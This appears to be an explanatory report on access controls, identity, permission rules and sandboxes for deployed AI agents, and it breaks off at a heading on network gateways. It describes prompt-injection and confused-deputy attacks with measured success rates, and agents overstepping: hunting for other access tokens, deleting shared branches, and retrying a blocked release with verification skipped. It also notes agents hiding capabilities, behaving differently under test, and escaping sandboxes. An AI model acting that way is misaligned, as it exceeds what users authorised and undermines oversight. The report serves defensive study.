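# Access controls and monitoring for deployed AI agents: what they prevent and how they affect trust between developers, users and regulators

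## What deployed agents do, what goes wrong and who has to trust whom

In an AI agent, a language model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and requests the next one. Agents run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages, often with nobody watching each step. Access controls limit which actions an agent can take. Monitoring examines or records those actions so that someone can notice a problem and stop it or trace it afterwards. Both have been used in computer security for decades, but they are harder to apply to agents because nobody specifies an agent's actions in advance.

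The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and supplies the agent built on it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems, and the user is the person who gives it a task. Regulators supervise developers and deployers. These parties see different parts of what an agent does, and a control that reassures one can expose another.

### The agent loop

Programmers call the software around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It first assembles the prompt, the text the model will receive, from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the machine and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a request to run a command, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.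 This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which is a message with no tool call. Because the harness keeps adding to the same prompt, a web page or file that the agent read early in a task can still influence choices it makes much later.

The model only produces text. A tool call takes effect when the harness executes it, and most controls apply between the call and its execution. Anthropic's documentation for agent developers makes the same distinction, with the model picking the tool and settings outside the model determining whether the call runs.

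A person who gets a bad command from a chatbot can catch it before running it, but an agent's harness may already have run the command by the time anyone sees it. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes more than its closing message, since its tool calls can change the machine along the way. Someone who reads only the closing message is relying on the model's account of the work, which can be wrong.

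Suppose a retailer runs a nightly job that reads the customer database and produces a sales report. The job has failed two nights in a row, and an employee asks an agent to fix it. The agent can change the code repository, query the customer database and reach the internet. It runs the job and gets an error about a missing column. It then reads the script and the database's list of columns, and finds that somebody has renamed one. The agent edits the script, runs the job again, gets a report and tells the employee that the job works. Anthropic describes a very similar repair, of failing software tests, that takes four passes through the agent's loop, and notes that a larger task can chain dozens of tool calls.

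### How the repair can go wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's programming agent, distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user authorised. For example, the retailer's agent might have a database account that cannot read the renamed column. It might then search the configuration files, find an administrator's password that a colleague left there, and use it to finish the report on time. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and it issued a command deleting them from the shared repository. Such actions are hard to catch because they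 look like reasonable problem-solving and involve no hostile reasoning.

An honest mistake is a misjudgement of how much an action will affect. For example, the agent tests its repaired script on what it believes is a practice copy of the database, but it is the live database, and the script begins by clearing last month's figures. The user would have approved the test if the agent had been right about the database. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic counts an attempted change to a live database among its overeager cases, though it could look like a mistake to an observer.

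In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, the agent might look up the error message online and open a page with instructions for any agent to send its configuration files to an outside address. The page's text enters the same prompt as the employee's request, and the model may follow the planted instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden target is the agent that sorts the mail.

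The remaining cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. For example, the agent might add a line to the nightly job to keep its database access open after the repair, though neither the employee nor any attacker asked for that. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. That statement is the developer's own and covers only its models at that date. The six agencies are more worried, and warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. If agents do behave differently during tests, a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence of how they will behave once deployed.

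Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, but the cause still matters for detection. A scanner can look for the hostile text that an injection leaves in something the agent read, but overeagerness leaves no such text. An honest mistake may depend on a fact, such as which database is live, that appears nowhere in the session record.

These four causes leave out malicious users. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to write files. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the group authorized to give such instructions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its access on behalf of someone who has less. The retailer has the same problem if an employee who isn't allowed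 to see customers' addresses asks the agent to add them to the report.

### Least privilege and the path of one tool call

The oldest answer to these problems is to limit the agent's privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out principles for protecting stored information, including least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. The main reason it gives, in a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. That reason applies well to agents because it holds whatever the cause of the error. An agent whose account can only read the database cannot clear last month's figures, and an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot make it do so through that account.

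Saltzer and Schroeder also used the term "confinement" for the problem of letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release the data. The retailer's agent poses this problem because it can both read customer records and reach the internet. Removing either ability closes that route for a leak.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A programmer can work out from a program's code what access it needs, but an agent discovers what it needs as it works. When an employee asks an agent to fix a fault, nobody knows yet whether the fault is in the script, the database or somewhere else. Agents end up with too much access because broad access saves interruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and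 reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's name. From such cases, the agencies conclude that organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that followed this advice strictly would not give an agent any access to its live customer database.

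Deployers who do go ahead have several controls to choose from. Take the call in which the agent asks to run the repaired script. If the retailer had installed everything available, the call would meet these controls, roughly in this order:

- The credentials that the retailer issued to the agent determine what the database will accept from it.
- A permission rule in the harness allows the call, denies it or refers it for a decision.
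- An approval prompt shows the employee a referred call and waits for a yes or a no.
- An automated reviewer, which is a separate model call, can make that decision in the employee's place.
- A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits the files, processes and network addresses that the script can reach while it runs.
- An input probe scans the script's output for planted instructions before the agent's model reads it.
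- A session monitor reads the sequence of calls for patterns that no single call would show, and can alert someone or pause the work.
- A log preserves the record for whoever has to investigate later.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when a control denies an agent's tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be safer, or it may be a way around the control. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent repeated the command with an option that skips verification. A control therefore has to hold against later attempts as well as the first.

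### Two kinds of error

Anthropic gives the standard measures for the two kinds of error a control can make. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the control lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags.

false-negative rate = dangerous actions let through ÷ all dangerous actions

false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked or flagged ÷ all harmless actions

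A control's false positive rate means little without its false negative rate, and vice versa, because a control that blocks everything has no false negatives and one that allows everything has no false positives.

The two rates also have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. If the retailer's agents make 10,000 calls in a month, 20 of them dangerous, a control with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% stops 18 of the dangerous calls and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its roughly 118 interventions are right, so an employee who deals with them all will mostly see false alarms. Even a low false-positive rate can make interruptions likely during a long task. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If 200 harmless calls each have an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance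 of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Both rates can be calculated only after somebody has sorted the actions into dangerous and harmless. For overeager actions, this means judging what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete the one whose name matched best. Whether that was dangerous depends on whose job it was and on what the user would have said if asked.

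### Who depends on whom

The retailer can check the repaired script line by line but not how the developer trained the model, so it relies on the developer to have built an agent that is safe to use on a database. It also relies on the developer to keep its data confidential, because the harness usually sends the whole conversation so far to the developer's servers with every query to the model, including any customer records the agent has pulled up. Chan observes in *Visibility into AI Agents* that companies that run agents for users tend to have access to all of the agents' inputs and outputs. Users may know little about what their agent is doing, and an outsider who deals with it may not even know that it is an agent. The retailer's customers are in the worst position, because their records are at stake and they chose neither the agent nor the company that built it.

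Developers depend on users in turn. A marketing manager and a thief can make the same request to export customer addresses, and the developer usually cannot tell which of them sent it. Some users run agents on their own hardware, where the developer sees nothing. Chan notes that these users would have to monitor their agents themselves, that some will not bother, and that self-monitoring does not stop people who intend misuse.

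Regulators need to know how often agents go wrong and how well the controls work, and developers hold much of that information. The incidents from Anthropic's log are public because Anthropic decided to publish them. A regulator that wants the rest has to rely on developers to look for failures, record them and hand over the records.

A developer that gives a regulator information about its agents relies on the regulator to use it fairly. Chan warns that whoever collects such information could abuse it for surveillance or sell personal data. Chan also warns that services might shut out agents from unapproved companies, which would leave users stuck with agents that serve them badly. Developers have another reason to be cautious, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more failures than one that hardly looks. If a regulator punished companies according to the number of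 incidents they reported, it would punish companies for monitoring their agents carefully.

Controls can shift these dependencies without removing them. If the developer monitors the retailer's sessions, the retailer faces less risk from a misbehaving agent but more from the developer, which could read, keep or lose the session data.

### Trust and assurance

Researchers have given *trust* a fairly exact meaning, though people use the word loosely when discussing AI. *Trust Versus Rationality* quotes a popular academic definition from Rousseau and colleagues in 1998, which describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects well of another's intentions or behaviour. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the person who trusts relies on the other to be both competent and willing, and that a guarantee would make trust unnecessary. One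 party usually trusts another to do a particular thing, so the retailer may trust a developer to build a capable agent but not to handle customer records.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when things go wrong. We are disappointed when an alarm clock we rely on breaks, but only someone we trusted can betray us. On this view, the retailer relies on the agent and trusts or distrusts the company behind it.

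*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), a psychological study, distinguishes assurance from trust. It defines assurance as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead the partner to cooperate, and trust as a favourable judgement of a partner about whom one has incomplete information. With agents, assurance can reasonably also include confidence based on technical limits and inspections. The study hypothesises that people who depend on assured relations tend to stay in them even when better partners are available elsewhere, and that trust helps them leave. Similarly, a retailer that has spent a year fitting permissions and monitors around one developer's agent may keep using it even when a better one is available.

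It is less clear how assurance affects trust within a relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who monitors and constrains another person trusts that person less, perhaps after a certain threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether a person who watches that vigilantly still trusts at all. The answer depends partly on how trust is defined, but experiments can test how control affects people's willingness to cooperate. Because trust concerns particular things, someone can have assurance about one thing and still rely on trust for another. A read-only account assures the retailer that the agent will not use it to alter the customer database. It does not show what the developer does with the customer records the agent has read, so the retailer still has to trust the developer about that.

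## Identities, credentials and permission rules

The easiest way to connect an agent to a database is to give it the login of the employee who started it. The database then cannot distinguish the agent's queries from the employee's, and the agent can reach everything the employee can. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out this arrangement for both reasons in Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He recommends giving every agent its own identity and, when an agent works for one person, including that person's identity in each request as well.

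### One request to the database

Suppose the retailer follows this advice, and its agent needs last night's sales figures to test the repaired script. The request goes through four steps before the database returns the figures.

The harness first proves which agent it is running. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, uses signed identity documents for this kind of proof. A server issues a short-lived document to a running program after checking facts about the program and its machine. A password would be weak proof, because anyone who copied it could pose as the agent.

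Next, the harness shows that the employee delegated the task. This is usually done with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The employee signs in to the retailer's authorisation server, sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The server issues an access token, a string of characters that the harness presents with each request. The token has a scope, such as reading sales data, and an expiry time. For an agent, it should also name both the employee and the agent, since a token that names only the employee would have the same problem as the shared login.

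A policy check outside the model then decides whether to allow the request by comparing the two identities, the operation and the table with rules that the retailer's administrators wrote. The check does not consider the model's reasons for requesting the data, so a web page that has misled the model does not affect the check.

If the permission rules allow an agent's database query, the query goes through a credential proxy, a program between the agent and the database. The proxy obtains a credential that lasts perhaps five minutes, attaches it to the query and returns only the result to the agent. The model never receives the credential, so it cannot copy it into a log or send it to an attacker.

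### How long a credential lasts and who holds it

Thakker treats a credential's lifetime and the use of a proxy as separate decisions. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential stays useful, while a proxy makes a leak less likely. Some services accept only a fixed key that never expires, and for those a proxy is the only way to keep the key away from the agent.

OAuth servers often issue a refresh token along with the access token, so that a program can get new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent that holds both effectively has a long-lived credential, even if each access token expires within minutes. Thakker also advises tying a token to the machine or container that requested it, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere. DPoP, an extension of OAuth, provides similar protection by requiring the program to sign each request with a private key, which a thief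 would also need.

A proxy that uses one shared credential for all agents makes them look identical in the database's logs. If it forwards the user's token to other services, the token can be stolen from any of them. Keeping the proxy's secrets on the same machine as the agent barely protects them. The most serious mistake is to attach credentials to any request the agent makes, because a hijacked agent can then use the database credential through the proxy without stealing it. Thakker therefore wants the proxy itself to have narrow rights and a fixed list of destinations.

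### Whose rights should count

Administrators usually write the rules for the policy check in one of two ways. Under role-based access control, they attach permissions to a role, such as "report maintainer", and then assign people or programs to the role. Under attribute-based access control, they write rules based on properties of the requester, the action and the data. A rule might allow any agent in the reporting department to read any table that is labelled as sales data and contains no personal information. Attributes can express finer distinctions and cover new tables automatically, but only if somebody labels the tables correctly.

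Both kinds of rule have to deal with two parties who have different rights. The retailer's agent may have access to customer addresses because it also maintains the delivery system. The employee may have permission to correct sales figures, which the agent never needs to do. Thakker's answer is that the agent can do only what both parties are allowed to do:

effective access = agent's rights ∩ user's rights

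| Action | Agent's rights | Employee's rights | Agent working for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the report script | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read customer addresses | Yes | No | No |
| Correct sales figures | No | Yes | No |
| Delete the customer table | No | No | No |

If the retailer used the agent's rights alone, the employee could get customer addresses by asking the agent for them. If it used the employee's rights alone, an agent that made a mistake or was hijacked could alter the accounts. When the retailer allows only what both sets of rights permit, a person never gains new access by asking an agent, and the agent never gains rights by working for someone senior.

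The rights that a user and an agent share can still be much broader than the task requires. When an administrator asks a broadly privileged agent to fix a typo, for example, their rights may overlap almost completely. The token's scope should therefore limit access further, to what the task requires.

Some agents have no single user. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets from all customers. It acts for the business, so it runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change only the labels and routing. Anyone who can send a ticket can put text in front of the agent, and there is no individual user whose rights could further limit what it does, so the permissions on its own account are the only limit. Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. An agent that manages servers could draft a change and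 test the plan, but applying it would require the same review as a human colleague's change.

### The confused deputy

In the agencies' example, an insider has an agent wipe firewall logs, making the agent a confused deputy. The intersection rule would block the request because the agent has permission to delete logs but the insider does not. The rule works in this case because the insider is also the recorded user.

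*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a homeowner installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier on a system that already has an agent for the door locks. The search agent cannot open the door itself, but it can message other agents, and its hidden instructions tell it to ask the lock agent to open the front door before every search. When the homeowner searches for something, the lock agent receives the message and unlocks the door. The researchers carried out this attack on several systems for running multiple agents. It also worked with a search agent that had no hidden instructions, if the agent retrieved a web page containing the instruction.

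The intersection rule wrongly allows the door to be opened here, because both the lock agent and the homeowner, who is the user on record, have the right to open it. Nobody with that right wanted the door open, but the check cannot detect this from the two identities alone. It would also need the source of the instruction.

### Leaving restraint to the model

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice a problem and decline to use their access rights when nothing else protects the system. They connected agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing things such as cloud systems, personal data and files. The servers used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools.

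The researchers generated 100 legitimate requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. They hid each malicious request in the kind of outside content an agent reads during a task, along with a plausible reason for the request. They ran each legitimate request with five randomly chosen attacks, giving 500 attack cases per model in each of two settings. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.

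The attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average when the agents chose each step after seeing the result of the last, and in 79.05% when they wrote a complete plan first and then followed it. Planning first helped GPT-5 and Gemini most clearly. Gemini's rate fell from 94.6% to 74.6%, but DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%. An agent that plans before it reads any hostile text can stick to that plan, but it is also less able to handle surprises.

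These averages combine very different harms, from disrupting cloud systems to mislabelling unfinished tasks. The models were somewhat more careful about destructive actions and often asked for confirmation, but the attacks still succeeded most of the time. Zhang and colleagues used attacks designed to be persuasive and tested no defences, so the figures show how often such attacks succeed when the model is the only safeguard. They don't estimate how often attacks on deployed agents succeed.

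Telling a model which tools it may use makes it choose forbidden ones less often, but doesn't reliably prevent it. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks designed to get them to use tools from a forbidden domain. In one task, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demands an urgent refund. When the models weren't told which tools were forbidden, they chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With a prompt that listed every permitted tool and prohibited the rest, the rate was 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

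The paper's abstract describes the higher range as the rate for models explicitly told not to use the tools, but the experiment gave them no such instruction. It also forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala let the models abstain and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained in 99% of cases and Llama in 13%. The requests differed from those in the main test, but the result suggests that some of Haiku's failures there occurred because it had to call a tool.

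### Checking actions outside the model

Uppala's alternative is a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the list before it reaches the model. Each tool has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent presents a signed token stating its role. A policy file maps roles to labels. When an agent requests the tool list, the proxy returns only the tools its role permits. The proxy checks permissions again when the agent calls a tool, because a model could invent a tool's name or copy one from an attacker's text. The proxy's median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine.

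With the proxy, the rate of unauthorised calls was 0% for all three models. As Uppala says, this follows from the design, since a model cannot choose a tool that isn't on its list. The experiment is more informative about the alternative of relying on prompts. The proxy never refused an authorised call, but shortening the list changed the models' behaviour in other ways. On ordinary permitted requests, Llama's success rate rose from 73.6% to 82.1% and Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%. When none of the permitted tools could do the job, Llama still called one of them 71% of the time.

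The guarantee assumes that the tokens and the tool list are sound, so it does not cover attackers who steal the key that signs the tokens or plant malicious descriptions in the tool list. It also does not cover an agent that passes work to a second agent with broader permissions, as in the front door case.

Restricting an agent to certain tools is also of limited use if it can run commands, because one command-line tool can do almost anything. Access controls then have to check the action itself. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. The agent proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. A separate executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the record.

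Approval in this system works like a single-use credential. When the gate approves a script, it records a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's exact contents. The executor recalculates the digest just before running the file and refuses to run it if the two differ. Without this check, the agent could get approval for a harmless script and then replace it. In an early version that lacked the check, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file, and none did after the fix. Across all 31 tests of altered or misused approvals, the executor's check of the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

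Jing's benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. Five of the disguised commands could not have run, so the main measure uses the other 117. With no controls, 98.3% of these succeeded. A gate that matched patterns in the command text reduced the success rate to 43.6%, and the full set of policy checks reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox to these checks, which does not depend on how the agent words a command, reduced it to 7.7%.

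The system wrongly denied six of 54 tasks, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). In all six, the gate approved writing files to a temporary folder, but the sandbox blocked the write because it allowed writing only in the working directory.

The 7.7% figure has several weaknesses. It comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave, which Jing then compared with real runs. The real runs gave a similar rate, five of 66, but none of the five successful attacks was among the five the model had predicted. Jing also used the benchmark to find and fix four defects in the system, then reported results on the same cases, which may make the final version look better than it is. The figure also covers only disguised attacks. For openly dangerous operations, Jing reports that the deployed system had a false-allow rate of 23.0% (17 of 74).

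All these rates count a request for human approval as if the agent had approved the action itself. That is reasonable for an agent running unattended, but too harsh when somebody is there to answer. This counting rule matters even more for Jing's comparison with models restrained only by a prompt. The prompt told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval for dangerous actions, and Jing reports that they permitted 78.1% of those actions. A model that followed the prompt and asked for approval would be counted as having permitted the action. GPT-6 Astra, which scored worst, asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls.

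### Tracking where an instruction came from

SEAgent, a framework built by Ji and colleagues, records whose text led to an action, which neither the tool filter nor the policy gate does. It labels each tool by its target, action and sensitivity, and by whether its results are trustworthy or private. It also labels agents and databases as trusted or unverified. During a task, it builds a graph whose arrows show information passing from one tool, agent or database to another.

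Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule denies a path of any length from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity. In the front-door example, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call even if the lock agent itself has permission to use the tool. Another rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions that follow from reading unfiltered outside content.

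Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two public collections of injection attacks. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent either, which they extended with attacks through a document database. They had no large benchmark for confused deputy attacks, so the evidence for that defence is a worked example.

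On a different set of ordinary tasks, the false-positive rate was zero for tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% for tasks with three or more. With the component that carries information between rounds of a conversation switched on, however, only 50.00% of SEAgent's tool calls in two-tool tasks were correct, against 74.39% for the unprotected agent. SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent in the other tasks, with 77.78% against 75.82% for one tool and 77.78% against 66.67% for three or more.

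These ordinary tasks may understate how often such rules interfere with legitimate work. The retailer's agent looks up an error message online and then edits a script to fix the error. If the retailer had labelled script editing as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the edit because the agent had read an unfiltered web page. An attacker's page could cause the same sequence of calls and produce the same graph.

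### What 0% means when the rule is too broad

Uppala reports a 0% rate of unauthorised actions, as do Ji and colleagues, but this measure excludes harmful actions that the rules permit. Suppose attackers hijack the retailer's agent 100 times. In 60 cases they try to issue refunds, which the rule forbids, and in 40 they export customer addresses, which it allows. A proxy that enforces the rule perfectly blocks all 60 refunds, so the rate of unauthorised calls is 0%. The false-negative rate, which is the share of all dangerous actions that get through, is 40%.

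In Uppala's test, the proxy protects against someone posing as a finance chief who asks an analytics agent for a refund. If the same person asked a payments agent, the proxy would show that agent the refund tool and let the call through, because refunds are within that agent's domain.

A rule can also permit the right tool but fail to stop the agent from misusing it. Ji and colleagues show this with CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a second model reads untrusted text. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans two calls, one to read the message and one to grant access. But an attacker's text in the message replaces the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the agent grants the attacker access even though every call was on the approved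 plan.

Labels create similar gaps. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule or a wrong label leaves the action unprotected. Both false alarms in its tests occurred after an agent had read Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted in real deployments. That would prevent the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the rule would no longer catch instructions planted there. They also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, so the framework doesn't address overeager actions or honest mistakes.

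Permissions can be too broad in combination even when each is reasonable. One of the retailer's agents might read customer records and write summaries to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and emails suppliers. Together they can send customer records to suppliers, though neither has permission to do so. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence each other through shared resources or messages, and reviewing their combined permissions. The proposal is theoretical and includes no measurements. How much an agent does also matters, as well as which actions it can take. Thakker describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud services in about 36 hours, and his list of rules includes a limit on spending or running time.

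Narrower rules are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to write because, as Ji and colleagues concede, people usually don't know in advance the smallest set of actions a request needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark in which leading models had to work out the permissions a task would need. The models both left out necessary access and granted access the task didn't require. People also grant unnecessary access when they write allow-rules that are too broad.

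Tu and Tu try to reduce the problem by training a model to use less authority. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for completing tasks and penalised it for using more access than each task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The tasks were synthetic, and these figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run scored 97.63% and the other two scored about 86%. Tu and Tu present the training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes. It could help most where a permission rule has to be broad, since a restrained agent would leave some of its permissions unused.

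### NIST's work on agent identity

Each deployer could design these arrangements for itself, but an agent often has to prove its identity to services run by other companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to establish common practice. By late October 2026, it had published principles for agent identity but no finished guide to applying them.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the wider programme on 17 February 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative, which supports industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), handles the work on identity and builds example systems from commercially available products. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption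 of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidates and reports that NCCoE also sought advice on auditing agents and limiting prompt injection.

In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) set out NIST's view of current practice. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns against giving agents a user's login, long-lived keys or all of the user's rights. The post also points to newer standards to address gaps in plain OAuth. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission in more detail than an ordinary scope, and Transaction Tokens carry the authorisation context along a chain of services. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines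 on protecting access tokens from misuse.

Booth (2026) and colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under the principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Preventing the confused deputy problem requires delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions together, because the principles treat no single measure as sufficient.

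NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and NCCoE still plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers before it publishes a practice guide with example designs. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback on a rolling basis. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) None of this binds deployers, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers require of suppliers and what supervisors expect of regulated companies.

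## Sandboxes that limit files, processes and network access

A permission rule can let the retailer's agent run the repaired report script, but it cannot control what the script does once it starts. The script might delete files or launch other programs, and none of that appears in the tool call. A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, whatever code it contains. In Jing's tests, a sandbox stopped most of the disguised commands that got past the policy checks.

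### How an operating system confines a program

To write to a disk or open a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the call. A sandbox configures the kernel to block certain calls from one program and from everything that program starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for Codex, explains that package managers and test runners inherit the limits when Codex launches them. Otherwise an agent could get around a limit by writing a script and running it.

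On macOS, Codex sandboxes commands with Seatbelt, a built-in system that limits a command to the operations permitted in a profile. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a command a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls.

Windows had no ready-made sandbox for a programming agent, so OpenAI built one, which Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI gives the sandbox its own identity, which can write only to the project folder and any other folders the user lists. Windows checks each write twice and allows it only if both the user and the sandbox identity have permission. The intersection rule, which limits an agent to the rights that both it and its user hold, works the same way.

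OpenAI took two attempts to block network access on Windows. The first version changed the settings that most programs read before they connect, so that their traffic went to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could bypass the settings and connect directly. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account and uses the firewall to block all of that account's outgoing traffic. Installing it requires administrator rights, a requirement OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

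### How much the sandbox shares with the host

All these techniques leave the agent's commands running on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Containers, which package a program with its own files and view of the system, also share that kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options for Claude Code and rates the effort of setting up each one.

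| Isolation | What runs inside | What it shares with the host | What a kernel flaw exposes | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around each command | Shell commands and the programs they start | Kernel, and any files the rules don't hide | The host | Minimal to low |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Commands, file tools and tool servers | Kernel, and any files the rules don't hide | The host | Low |
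| Container | The agent and its development environment | Kernel and any shared folders | The host | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The agent and a full operating system | Physical hardware and any shared folders | The virtual machine, unless the virtualisation software is flawed too | High |

Sandboxing each command also leaves parts of the agent outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, MCP servers and the tools that read and edit files run directly on the host. Permission rules cover the file tools, but MCP servers run with no sandbox. Anthropic therefore considers per-command sandboxing insufficient for fully unattended work.

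Virtual machines offer the strongest separation, but they can be a poor fit for a programming agent on a laptop, which needs the user's own files and tools. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, partly because it would have put Codex on a separate desktop without those files and tools. Haugland and two colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that virtual machines on macOS started too slowly and used too much memory. Both companies settled for sandboxes that share the host's kernel on those systems. Capable models have escaped sandboxes during testing, so deployers should also limit what an agent could reach if the sandbox failed.

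### The network gateway

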